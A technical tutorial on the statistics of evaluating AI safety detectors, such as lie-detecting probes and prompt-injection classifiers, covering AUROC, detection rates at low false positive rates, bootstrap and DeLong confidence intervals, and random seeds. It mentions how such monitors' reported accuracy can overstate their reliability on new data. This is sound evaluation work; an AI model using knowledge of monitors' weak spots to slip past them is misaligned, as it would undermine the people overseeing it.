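# Statistical reliability of detector results: bootstrap confidence intervals, seeds and reproducible benchmarks

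## Scores, thresholds and what makes a detector's result vary

A detector is a binary classifier that gives each input a score. A higher score means the input is more likely to belong to a target class. In AI safety, the target class is usually something a developer or an auditor wants to catch, such as a lie in a language model's reply, a request for help with a cyberattack, or a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in an email or web page to make an AI system follow their instructions). A detector's builders test it on a finite set of labelled examples and publish one or two numbers. Another set of examples from the same source would have given somewhat different numbers, and so might a second training run. The smaller these differences are, the more statistically reliable the result is. Researchers usually use confidence intervals, random seeds and archived benchmarks to report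 or control them.

The same statistics apply to probes, which are small models that take a language model's internal activations as input, and to detectors that take text. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to separate lies from honest replies in four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen text-based detectors that screen a tool's output, such as email search results, before an AI agent acts on it.

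### From scores to AUROC

A detector flags an input if the input's score is at or above a threshold. Some developers flag only scores strictly above it, which makes a difference only when a score equals the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does this with probes that look for cyber misuse in requests to Google's models. Test examples that belong to the target class are positives, and the rest are negatives. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positives the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives it flags.

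Suppose a detector scores three positives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three negatives at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the positives and one of the negatives, so TPR is 2/3 and FPR is 1/3. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive and still flags the same two positives. Lowering it to 0.4 flags all three positives, but FPR returns to 1/3. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, from one so high that nothing is flagged to one so low that everything is.

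The area under that curve is the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counted as one half, so one can compute it without drawing anything. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positive at 0.9 beats all three negatives, and so does the one at 0.8. The positive at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 and loses to 0.7. That makes 8 wins in 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.889. Had the last positive scored 0.7, it would have tied with the top negative, and the count would have been 8.5 of 9, or 0.944. In general, for $n_+$ positives with scores $s_i$ and $n_-$ negatives with scores $s_j$,

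$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i=s_j)\right].$$

The area under the curve is also 8/9, since the curve has height 2/3 over the first third of the FPR axis and height 1 over the rest (2/9 + 6/9). A detector that scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every positive above every negative has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all six by ten doesn't change it.

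### Mostly harmless traffic

AUROC needs no threshold, so it suits researchers who want to know whether a signal exists. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of how language models represent different types of lie, uses it as the main metric for that reason, but notes that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives. A deployed detector runs at one threshold, and most of its inputs are harmless.

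Suppose one input in a thousand is an injection. An FPR of 1% then produces about ten false alarms for every injection that arrives, whether or not the detector catches it. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in the traffic, the share of flagged inputs that really belong to the target class, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

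Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, calculated how the precision of a fine-tuned text classifier changes with the proportion of injections in its input. The classifier's threshold, TPR and FPR were the same throughout. With 90 harmless inputs to every 10 injections, precision was 0.893. It fell to 0.431 at 99 to 1 and to 0.070 at 999 to 1, where about thirteen of every fourteen flags would be false alarms.

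Each false alarm also does harm. In the agent setting that Liu studied, the system drops a flagged tool output or halts, and the user loses the task. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The common remedy in published evaluations is to report TPR at a fixed FPR. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags a stated small share of negatives, then reports the share of positives it catches. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. In the six-score example, the TPR at an FPR of zero is 2/3. An FPR of 1% is impossible there because three negatives allow only FPRs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

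One might hope that a high AUROC implies a good TPR at low FPR. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show exactly why it need not. They consider a reviewer who can inspect only a share $m$ of a language model's answers and starts with those that look most likely to be wrong. Write $R(m)$ for the share of wrong answers the reviewer finds, and $\pi$ for the share of answers that are wrong. Then

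$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm=\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{AUROC}.$$

At a given $\pi$, AUROC determines the average catch over all review budgets, and a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. (With the six scores as the whole population, $\pi$ is 1/2 and both sides equal 25/36.) In one experiment on school mathematics problems, Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the model's stated probability that its answer was right. The AUROC comparison did not establish a difference. At a 5% budget, however, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

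AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR can move in opposite directions. When Liu gave one small detector the user's request along with the tool output, its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. The detector's documentation does not describe that use, so this result is weak evidence about whether such context helps in general. It does show that AUROC cannot substitute for the TPR at the threshold someone will use.

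### One test set out of many

The AUROC and TPR are each computed from one test set, which statisticians treat as a random sample from a population, meaning all the inputs that the same source could have supplied. The detector has a true AUROC and a true TPR on that population, which nobody observes, and the test set gives an estimate of each. These estimates change from one sample to the next, which is called sampling variation. Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that a detector that catches 90% of the positives in one test set may have a true rate well below or above 90%.

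The standard error measures the variation as the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. For a proportion at a fixed threshold, it is estimated by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In one of Anglin's examples, a classifier catches 264 of 300 positives, which gives a TPR of 0.88 and a standard error of about 0.019. With 30 positives and the same TPR, the standard error would be about 0.059. It is roughly three times as large with a tenth as many examples because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

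A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It runs from 0.843 to 0.917 for the 300 positives and from 0.763 to 0.996 for the 30.

People commonly read the first of these as a 95% probability that the true TPR lies between 0.843 and 0.917. That is a mistake. The true TPR is a fixed number, and once the interval is on the page it either contains that number or does not. What varies is the interval, which would have come out differently with another test set, and the 95% is the share of such intervals that the method aims to get right. This share is the coverage. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, measured it directly. They fitted distributions to the outputs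 of real models, treated each fitted distribution as the population so that the true value was known, and in their main set-up drew 10,000 test sets from it. They computed an interval from each and counted how many contained the truth. Coverage, they stress, belongs to a series of intervals and has no meaning for a single one. (Someone who wants a probability statement about this particular range needs a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from a prior belief about the true value.)

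A 95% confidence interval can also contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In Anglin's simulations of small test sets and rare classes, the simple formula above and the basic percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods, and their coverage sometimes fell far below 95%.

The population that a confidence interval describes is the source of the test examples. The developers of PromptGuard, a popular prompt-injection detector, reported a TPR of 71% at 1% FPR on their own evaluation. On the dataset behind *PromptShield* (2025), its TPR was 12.8% with the threshold adjusted to keep the FPR at or below 1%. A confidence interval around the 71% would have described only further test sets like the developers' own.

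### Resampling, random numbers and seeds

The bootstrap estimates how much a metric would vary over new test sets from the real population, without collecting those test sets or relying on the assumptions about score distributions behind the ready-made formulas for AUROC. It uses the test set as a stand-in for the population. The evaluator draws many resamples from the test set with replacement, each the same size as the test set, and computes the metric on each one. The spread of those values is the estimate of how much the metric would vary. The method works to the extent that the test set resembles the population, because a kind of attack that is missing from the test set will also be missing from every resample.

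A computer draws at random using a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of numbers that look random, although each is calculated from the one before. The starting value is called the seed. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. A seed of 7 always produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on, while a seed of 2 produces 13, 4, 7, 6. Real generators run much longer before repeating, but the same algorithm with the same seed still gives the same sequence. The resampling seed fixes which examples the bootstrap draws. The training seed fixes the random choices made while a detector learns. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists several of these choices: how the data are split, the order in which examples arrive, random alterations to the examples, the model's starting weights, and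 random steps inside the learning algorithm.

Two people who set out to obtain "the same" result can therefore disagree for four separate reasons.

| Source of variation | What differs between two attempts | In an ordinary bootstrap interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | Which positives and negatives the evaluator happened to collect | Yes: this is what it measures |
| Resamples | Which examples the bootstrap drew from one and the same test set | Only as slight noise in the endpoints |
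| Training run | Starting weights, data order and other random choices in training | No |
| Hardware and software | How the machine and its libraries carried out the arithmetic | No |

The noise from resampling is called Monte Carlo error. Using more resamples reduces it but takes more computing time. Reducing the sampling variation that the interval measures requires more test examples.

Hardware and software affect a detector's scores because computers round after each operation. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A graphics chip that sums in a different order can change the last digits of a score, and coarser number formats change it more. Liu used one language model as a detector and found that its AUROC with weights compressed to 4 bits was within 0.02 of its AUROC at 16 bits. A difference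 of 0.02 is harmless for many purposes, but too large for reproducing a result to three decimal places.

An ordinary bootstrap interval is conditional on the trained detector: the evaluator holds the detector fixed and measures how its result varies with the test examples. André and colleagues distinguish this from the reliability of the whole learning procedure, and note that the fixed model is the relevant one when someone is about to put it into use. To claim that one training method beats another, an evaluator must also account for variation between training runs, which can be large. Across five seeds, the threshold that Shire and Kim tuned for one architecture ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. They report the bootstrap interval over test examples and the standard deviation over seeds separately.

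Readers can't tell from the word "bootstrap" alone which source of variation an author measured. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 seeds, then resampled the seeds but not the test examples to estimate how often one design would beat another. Their frequencies therefore reflect variation between training runs.

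## Building a bootstrap interval for AUROC

To build a bootstrap interval for AUROC, the evaluator runs the detector once on the test set and saves each example's score and label. Every later step uses only these saved numbers, so the method takes little compute. André and colleagues needed about 23 seconds on one laptop core for 9,999 resamples of a 1,000-example test set, with unoptimized code.

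### From saved scores to two percentiles

The 95% percentile interval comes from six steps:

1. Compute the AUROC of the whole test set. This is the estimate to report, whatever the resamples look like.
2. Set the resampling seed, once.
3. Draw $n_+$ scores with replacement from the positives and $n_-$ scores with replacement from the negatives. Each score keeps its label.
4. Compute the AUROC of this resample, counting ties as one half, and store it.
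5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $B$ stored values. Let the random generator run on between resamples, because resetting the seed each time would produce the same resample $B$ times.
6. Sort the stored values and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With $B$ = 9,999 these are the 250th and the 9,750th values.

In the earlier example, the positives scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the negatives scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave an AUROC of 8/9. One resample might contain the positives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three negatives, and each 0.4 is higher than only the 0.2. The positive therefore has the higher score in 5 of the 9 pairs, so the resample's AUROC is 5/9, or about 0.556.

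With so few scores, we can list every possible resample instead of drawing them at random. The detector misorders only one pair in the original data, the positive scored 0.4 and the negative scored 0.7. A resample with $k$ copies of the 0.4 and $m$ copies of the 0.7 has $km$ misordered pairs out of nine, so its AUROC is $1-km/9$. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw the positives and 27 to draw the negatives, which gives 729 equally likely resamples.

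| AUROC of the resample | 0 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws out of 729 | 1 | 12 | 36 | 24 | 144 | 144 | 368 |

The two lowest AUROC values make up 1.8% of the draws, and adding 0.556 brings the total to 6.7%, so the 2.5th percentile is 0.556. The 97.5th percentile is 1, which gives a percentile interval from 0.556 to 1. This interval is too wide to be informative, as expected with only six scores.

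More than half of the draws have an AUROC of exactly 1, so the median of the resamples is 1, although the test set's AUROC is 0.889. The interval function in pROC, an R package for ROC analysis, outputs the lower bound, the median and the upper bound, according to its help page, *Compute the confidence interval of the AUC*. Someone who bootstraps and then copies the middle number is reporting the resamples' median instead of the AUROC from step 1, which is the number to publish.

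### Should every resample have the same number of positives?

Step 3 resamples each class separately, which is called stratified resampling. The alternative is to pool all the examples and draw without regard to label, so the number of positives varies between resamples. A pooled resample can contain only one class, which leaves its AUROC undefined. This happens in one in 32 pooled resamples of the six scores. With 5 positives among 1,000 examples, about 0.7% of pooled resamples contain no positives. pROC stratifies by default. When stratification is turned off, it discards resamples that contain only one class and prints a warning, and its help page suggests stratifying when the classes are very unequal.

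In principle, the choice should depend on how the evaluator collected the test set. An evaluator who sets out to gather 200 injections and 1,000 harmless emails fixes the class counts in advance, so a repeat of the study would have the same counts. If the evaluator instead samples 1,200 emails from real traffic and labels them afterwards, only the total is fixed.

Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, argue that the usual formulas for AUROC confidence intervals wrongly treat the number of examples in each class as fixed, since researchers often control only the total. They derived an interval that allows these counts to vary and tested it on simulated data in which each example's class was random. It did no better than the standard DeLong interval, which treats the counts as fixed. With 200 test examples, the new interval contained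 the fitted model's true AUROC in 93.7% of simulations and DeLong's did in 94.6%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 94.8% and 94.9%. With only 20, the new interval was much worse, at 72.7% against 91.5%.

The distinction matters so little because a detector's true AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of classes. Consider a test set of 200 positives and 1,000 negatives on which a detector has an AUROC of 0.93. In pooled resamples the number of positives mostly falls between 175 and 225. Resamples with fewer positives are a little noisier and those with more are a little steadier, and the net effect is to raise the variance of the AUROC by roughly 0.4%. So for AUROC it makes sense to stratify and avoid the one-class resamples. (Precision does depend on the mix, so an interval for it should let the share of positives vary if it varied in the sampling.)

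### A standard error from the AUROC alone

Estimating the standard error roughly before running any code helps with checking the code and planning a test set. The detector with an AUROC of 0.93 ranks the positive above the negative in 93% of its 200,000 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.93\times0.07/200{,}000}$, or about 0.0006. That is more than twenty times too small, because the same 200 positives appear in all the pairs. One unusually low-scoring positive can rank below hundreds of negatives.

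The correct variance takes this sharing into account. Write $A$ for the true AUROC and ignore ties. The AUROC of a test set is an average of wins and losses over $n_+n_-$ pairs, so its variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs, divided by the square of the number of pairs. A pair's covariance with itself is $A(1-A)$. Two pairs with the same negative but different positives are both wins with some probability $Q_1$, and their covariance is $Q_1-A^2$. Two pairs with the same positive but different negatives are both wins with probability $Q_2$, and their covariance is $Q_2-A^2$. Pairs with no example in common have zero covariance. Each pair shares its negative with $n_+-1$ others and its positive with $n_--1$ others, which gives

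$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{A})=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}.$$

So far this holds for any continuous scores. To use it one still needs $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and the Hanley–McNeil formula obtains them from $A$ by assuming a shape for the scores. Suppose that a negative exceeds the value $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ and a positive does so with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is less than 1. (The real scores need not look like this. Only their order matters, so it is enough that some order-preserving change of scale would give them this shape.) Averaging over the negative's score gives

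$$A=\int_0^\infty e^{-t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+\lambda},\qquad Q_1=\int_0^\infty e^{-t}e^{-2\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1}{1+2\lambda}.$$

A positive with score $t$ beats two random negatives with probability $(1-e^{-t})^2$, and averaging that over the positives gives $Q_2=1-\frac{2\lambda}{1+\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda}$. Substituting $\lambda=(1-A)/A$ leaves

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

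For an AUROC of 0.93, $A^2$ is 0.8649, $Q_1$ is 0.8692 and $Q_2$ is 0.8963. The three terms in the numerator are 0.065, 0.848 and 31.338. Their sum divided by 200,000 is 0.000161, and the square root of that, 0.0127, is the standard error. The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC runs from 0.905 to 0.955. A percentile bootstrap on 1,200 scores of this shape would give roughly the same range.

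Nearly all of the variance comes from the third term, which reflects how much the positives differ in the share of negatives they outscore. The evaluator can reduce this term only by collecting more positives. The table gives the standard error for four test sets, all with an AUROC of 0.93. The last column uses normal score distributions with the same spread in both classes instead of the Hanley–McNeil assumption.

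| Positives | Negatives | Standard error (Hanley–McNeil) | 95% interval (Hanley–McNeil) | Standard error (normal scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.0127 | 0.905 to 0.955 | 0.0094 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.0126 | 0.905 to 0.955 | 0.0088 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.0066 | 0.917 to 0.943 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0561 | 0.820 to 1.040 | 0.0385 |

Quadrupling the negatives from 1,000 to 4,000 barely changes the standard error, and even unlimited negatives would only lower it to 0.0125. Quadrupling the positives cuts it almost in half. This makes the standard error hard to reduce in benchmarks for rare behaviours, because good examples of deception or novel attacks are much harder to collect than harmless text.

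The exact figures call for caution because, as the last column shows, the same AUROC and test-set size give a standard error of 0.0127 under one assumption and 0.0094 under the other. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that planned sample sizes are very sensitive to assumptions about this variance, which depends on two correlation parameters. The formula above expresses these parameters through $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. An evaluator who has the scores can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, but one who has only a published AUROC and the class counts has to guess them, and Hanley–McNeil is a reasonable guess.

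### The DeLong variance

DeLong's method estimates the variance from the scores without assuming a shape. For each positive, compute the share of negatives it beats, counting ties as one half, and call it $V_i$. For each negative, compute the share of positives that beat it, and call it $W_j$. The average of the $V_i$ is the AUROC, and so is the average of the $W_j$. If $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$ are the ordinary sample variances of the two lists, then

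$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\widehat{A})=\frac{s_V^2}{n_+}+\frac{s_W^2}{n_-}.$$

In the six-score example, the three positives score above 3/3, 3/3 and 2/3 of the negatives. The sample variance of those shares is 1/27, and dividing by 3 gives 1/81. The negatives contribute another 1/81, because two positives score above the 0.7 negative and all three score above the other two negatives. The standard error is $\sqrt{2/81}$, or 0.157. The standard deviation of the AUROC over the 729 possible resamples is 0.148, so the two methods give similar results even with only six scores.

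The DeLong and bootstrap variance estimates agree better as both classes grow, because they estimate the same quantity from the same data and differ only in terms that shrink faster than the variance. The two methods construct their intervals differently. The DeLong interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction and assumes the AUROC is nearly normally distributed over repeated samples. For the six scores it runs from 0.581 to 1.197, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The percentile interval never goes above 1 and can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other. The two intervals will therefore be nearly identical when each class has plenty of examples and the AUROC is well below 1, but will differ when positives are scarce or the detector is close to perfect.

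One way to fix the overshoot is to compute the interval on the logit scale, $\log(A/(1-A))$, and convert the endpoints back. The six-score interval becomes 0.26 to 0.99. For the 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, with the standard error of 0.0127, the interval changes from [0.905, 0.955] to [0.901, 0.951]. Kampf and colleagues recommend the logit for their own interval, although it changed coverage very little in their simulations at sample sizes of 200 and above.

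DeLong's interval did well in those simulations once the samples were large enough. Kampf and colleagues drew normally distributed scores for equal numbers of positives and negatives, with a true AUROC of 0.76 in one set-up and 0.92 in another.

| Test examples | Coverage of DeLong at AUROC 0.76 | Coverage of DeLong at AUROC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 79.1% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 2,000 | 95.1% | 95.0% |

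A better detector thus needs a larger test set before its interval can be trusted. In the same paper, Kampf and colleagues proved that the "Mann–Whitney interval" for AUROC is identical to DeLong's when no scores tie. Textbooks and comparison studies often list it as a separate method, and one study had tested it against DeLong's.

*Display and Analyze ROC Curves*, the manual for pROC (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025), explains that the package uses DeLong's method whenever it can, because that method is always faster than bootstrapping. If the user asks for the bootstrap, the package draws 2,000 stratified resamples by default and uses the percentile method. It also switches to the bootstrap automatically for the area under only part of the curve, where it does not support DeLong's method. An AUROC interval described only as computed "with pROC" is therefore most likely a DeLong interval.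 DeLong's variance formula also extends to the difference in AUROC between two detectors on one test set.

### Basic and BCa intervals

The percentile interval uses the $B$ resampled AUROCs as they are. Two other common intervals start from the same values and apply a correction.

The basic interval, also known as the reverse percentile interval, aims to correct for bias. It assumes that a resample differs from the test set in the same way that the test set differs from the population. If the resampled AUROCs tend to be lower than the test set's AUROC, then the test set's AUROC is probably lower than the true value, and the interval should move up. The interval runs from $2\widehat{A}-A^*_{97.5}$ to $2\widehat{A}-A^*_{2.5}$, where $\widehat{A}$ is the test set's AUROC and $A^*_{2.5}$ and $A^*_{97.5}$ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled AUROCs. For example, if the test set's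 AUROC is 0.93 and the percentiles are 0.903 and 0.953, the basic interval is 0.907 to 0.957, which is the percentile interval flipped around the estimate.

Resampled AUROC values usually have their long tail on the low side, but the basic interval flips that tail to the high side. In the six-score example, the interval runs from 0.778 to 1.222, so it leaves out plausible low values and extends past 1, the highest possible AUROC.

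The BCa interval (for "bias-corrected and accelerated") keeps the resampled values where they are and changes which percentiles to read off. It uses two numbers. The bias constant $z_0$ comes from the share of resamples at or below $\widehat{A}$. If that share is exactly half, $z_0$ is zero. The acceleration $a$ measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. To estimate it, the evaluator leaves out one test example at a time, recomputes the AUROC each time, and measures how lopsided the resulting values are. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the lower end of the interval is the resampled value at the percentile

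$$\alpha_1=\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a\,(z_0-1.96)}\right),$$

and the upper end replaces $-1.96$ with $+1.96$. When $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, this gives the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles again.

Acceleration matters for AUROC because the standard error of an AUROC estimate shrinks as the true AUROC approaches 1. If the true AUROC is lower than the estimate, the sampling variation is larger than it would be at the estimated value, so low true values are more compatible with the data than the percentile interval implies. For the six scores, $z_0$ is $-0.012$ and $a$ is $-0.048$, so the BCa interval runs from the 1.4th to the 96.2nd percentile of the bootstrap distribution. Its lower end is 0.333, compared with 0.556 for the percentile interval.

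| Method | Interval for the six scores | What it adjusts for |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.556 to 1 | Nothing beyond the spread of the resamples |
| Basic | 0.778 to 1.222 | Bias, by reflecting the resamples around the estimate |
| BCa | 0.333 to 1 | Bias, and a standard error that changes with the true value |
| DeLong | 0.581 to 1.197 | Nothing: it assumes a normal distribution |

Four methods that look defensible give four different intervals here, but this is mostly a problem with very small test sets. In practice, we need to know how many examples are enough for the choice of method to stop mattering.

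### How often the intervals contain the true AUROC

André and colleagues answered this for medical image analysis with the coverage simulations described earlier, which start from real models instead of textbook distributions. They paired 12 classification tasks, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal photographs, with 19 trained models, making 228 combinations. For each combination they compared percentile, basic and BCa intervals on simulated test sets of nine sizes, from 10 to 250 examples. They also used larger test sets for some metrics. For AUROC averaged over classes, these had 500 and 1,000 examples, with fewer draws to save computing time.

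In the median combination of model and task, the percentile interval for AUROC reached 92.5% coverage at about 25 test examples. The intervals reach this coverage because they are very wide at that size, so good coverage does not mean that 25 examples are enough. In the median combination, the interval was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 examples. The detector with 200 positives and 1,000 negatives had a similar interval, 0.050 wide. Two detectors with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.95 can easily have overlapping intervals on test sets of that size.

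Among the bootstrap methods, the basic interval was usually the worst. In one comparison it differed from the percentile interval by 0.003 on average, which lowered coverage by two percentage points. BCa had better coverage than percentile for AUROC when the test set was small, but it failed badly in other settings. For the median of a metric over test images, its coverage got worse as the test set grew, because leaving out one observation barely changes a median and the acceleration is then estimated from two or three distinct values. André and colleagues judged the percentile interval the most robust across settings.

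The evidence that BCa is better than percentile for an ordinary detector is indirect. Half of the 12 tasks had more than two classes, so their AUROC had to be averaged in one of two ways. Macro-averaging computes one AUROC per class and takes the mean. Micro-averaging turns every example into several yes-or-no decisions, one per class, and pools them all. With two classes whose scores add up to 1, only the macro average equals the detector's AUROC. The statistical tests that favoured BCa used the micro average, and coverage was generally lower with the macro average. The evidence does agree with the theory, since AUROC is skewed in the way BCa corrects for.

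The populations were also smoothed copies of real data, and all of them came from medicine. A text detector's scores may pile up near 0 and 1 more than an X-ray model's do. Still, there is no obvious reason for the ranking of methods to reverse, and the differences are small for a test set with a few hundred examples in each class. The percentile interval is a sensible default. With a few dozen positives, it is worth computing BCa as well, and a large gap between the two suggests that neither is very reliable. SciPy's bootstrap function returns BCa by default, so Python users have to request the percentile interval explicitly.

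Obuchowski and Lieber studied AUROC intervals for small samples in 1998. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, still found that many methods performed poorly with small samples or large AUROCs. Small samples were normal in their field; they cite a review of brain imaging for Parkinson's disease in which the median study had 32 participants. Detector evaluations usually have more than 32 examples, but not always more than 32 positives.

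### When one class is rare

A test set can have too few positives even when its total size seems adequate. André and colleagues examined the combinations with unusually poor coverage at 50 test examples. For accuracy, all of them came from datasets with unequal classes. The most extreme was a set of skin lesion images in which the rarer class made up about 2%. For six of the 19 models on that dataset, a nominal 95% interval for accuracy contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Coverage for balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates in the two classes, was as low as 8% for one model.

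A sample of 50 from that dataset contains one image of the rarer class on average, and about 40% of such samples contain none. If a sample's only rare image happens to be easy, the model looks good on that class in every resample that includes it.

The paper lists these failures for accuracy and balanced accuracy but not for AUROC. The same mechanism should apply to AUROC, because resampling three positives can only repeat their three scores. Stratified resampling prevents resamples without positives but adds no information about what other positives would look like. In the table of standard errors, 10 positives and 1,000 negatives likewise give an interval that extends past 1, despite the total of 1,010 examples. When applying such coverage results to an unbalanced test set, it is safer to go by the size of the rarer class than by the total number of examples.

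### When the classes separate perfectly

If every positive in the test set scores above every negative, the AUROC is 1. Resamples draw from the same scores, so their AUROCs are also 1, and the percentile interval runs from 1 to 1. DeLong's variance is zero because every positive outscores 100% of the negatives. The Hanley–McNeil variance is also zero. BCa fails because leaving out an example never changes the AUROC, which makes the acceleration formula 0/0.

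An interval of zero width suggests a certainty that a small test set can't support. Kampf and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 648 features from heart recordings to a subsample of 100 patients' records, and it separated its training examples perfectly. All four interval methods they tried gave an AUROC interval of 1 to 1. On the separate test examples, the AUROC was 0.378, which is worse than guessing. Most of that drop came from overfitting, which a proper test set would have exposed. But even on a proper test set, a detector can separate 20 positives from 20 negatives perfectly by luck, and the bootstrap interval would again have zero width.

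A simple argument gives a usable lower bound. Let $m$ be the number of examples in the smaller class. Match each of them with a different example from the other class, without looking at the scores. The $m$ matched pairs have no examples in common, so they are independent, and the detector wins each one with probability $A$. It wins all of them with probability $A^m$. The values of $A$ for which this is at least 2.5% run from

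$$0.025^{1/m}$$

to 1. This is the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, for $m$ successes in $m$ trials. (If ties are possible, the chance of an outright win is at most $A$, and the bound still holds.) For 20 positives and any larger number of negatives, the interval is 0.832 to 1. It is 0.929 to 1 for 50 positives and 0.982 to 1 for 200. The bound is cautious because it throws away most of the pairs, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the scores.

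Alongside this interval, an evaluator can report the class counts and the gap between the lowest positive score and the highest negative score. A wide gap is some reassurance that the classes would stay separated on new examples. If the gap is only in the third decimal place, a few more examples would probably have closed it. If the detector matters, a harder test set is the better remedy, because AUROC can't show which of two detectors is better when both score 1 on the same examples.

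## Building an interval for the detection rate at a low false positive rate

The mismatch that Liu found between AUROC and the TPR at a strict threshold also appears in biometrics, with larger gaps. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, tested seven systems that judge whether two faces, voices, irises or fingerprints belong to the same person. One voice system had an AUROC of 1.000 (after rounding) and a TPR of 94.9% at an FPR of 0.1%. Another had an AUROC of 0.975 but a TPR of 45.3% at the same FPR.

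For faces, FaceNet had the higher AUROC (0.985 against 0.979 for ArcFace), but ArcFace had the higher TPR at 0.1% FPR (92.2% against 91.4%). The 95% intervals do not overlap on either metric, but they are probably too narrow, because Ahmed and Imtiaz resampled image pairs as if they were independent, even though the same people appear in many pairs. They acknowledge this and single out the face result as one to check again. The voice result is much safer because the gap is almost 50 points.

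A published TPR at low FPR needs its own interval, and the right method depends on how the threshold was chosen. If someone fixed the threshold before seeing the test set, the TPR is an ordinary proportion, and a standard formula for proportions is enough. If the evaluator chose the threshold so that 1% of the test negatives score at or above it, the threshold is also an estimate, and the interval has to account for how it would vary between test sets.

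### A threshold fixed on other data

The detector from the previous section has an AUROC of 0.93 on 200 positives and 1,000 negatives. If it comes with a threshold and flags 81 of the 200 positives, its TPR is 40.5%. The simple interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 33.7% to 47.3%.

That interval uses the standard error at the observed TPR, which causes trouble when the TPR is close to 0 or 1. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate value instead. It contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p$ lies within $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of $p$, where $z$ is 1.96. Solving that condition for $p$ gives

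$$\frac{x+\frac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2},$$

where $x$ is the number of positives flagged and $n$ is the number of positives. The midpoint is what the TPR would be with about two extra hits and two extra misses, so it lies slightly closer to one half than the observed value. (The Agresti–Coull interval adds exactly two of each and then applies the simple formula.) For 81 of 200, the Wilson interval is 33.9% to 47.4%.

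The Clopper–Pearson interval starts from the binomial distribution itself and needs no normal approximation. Its lower end is the rate at which 81 or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 81 or fewer would. In general,

$$\text{lower}=\text{Beta}_{0.025}(x,\;n-x+1),\qquad \text{upper}=\text{Beta}_{0.975}(x+1,\;n-x),$$

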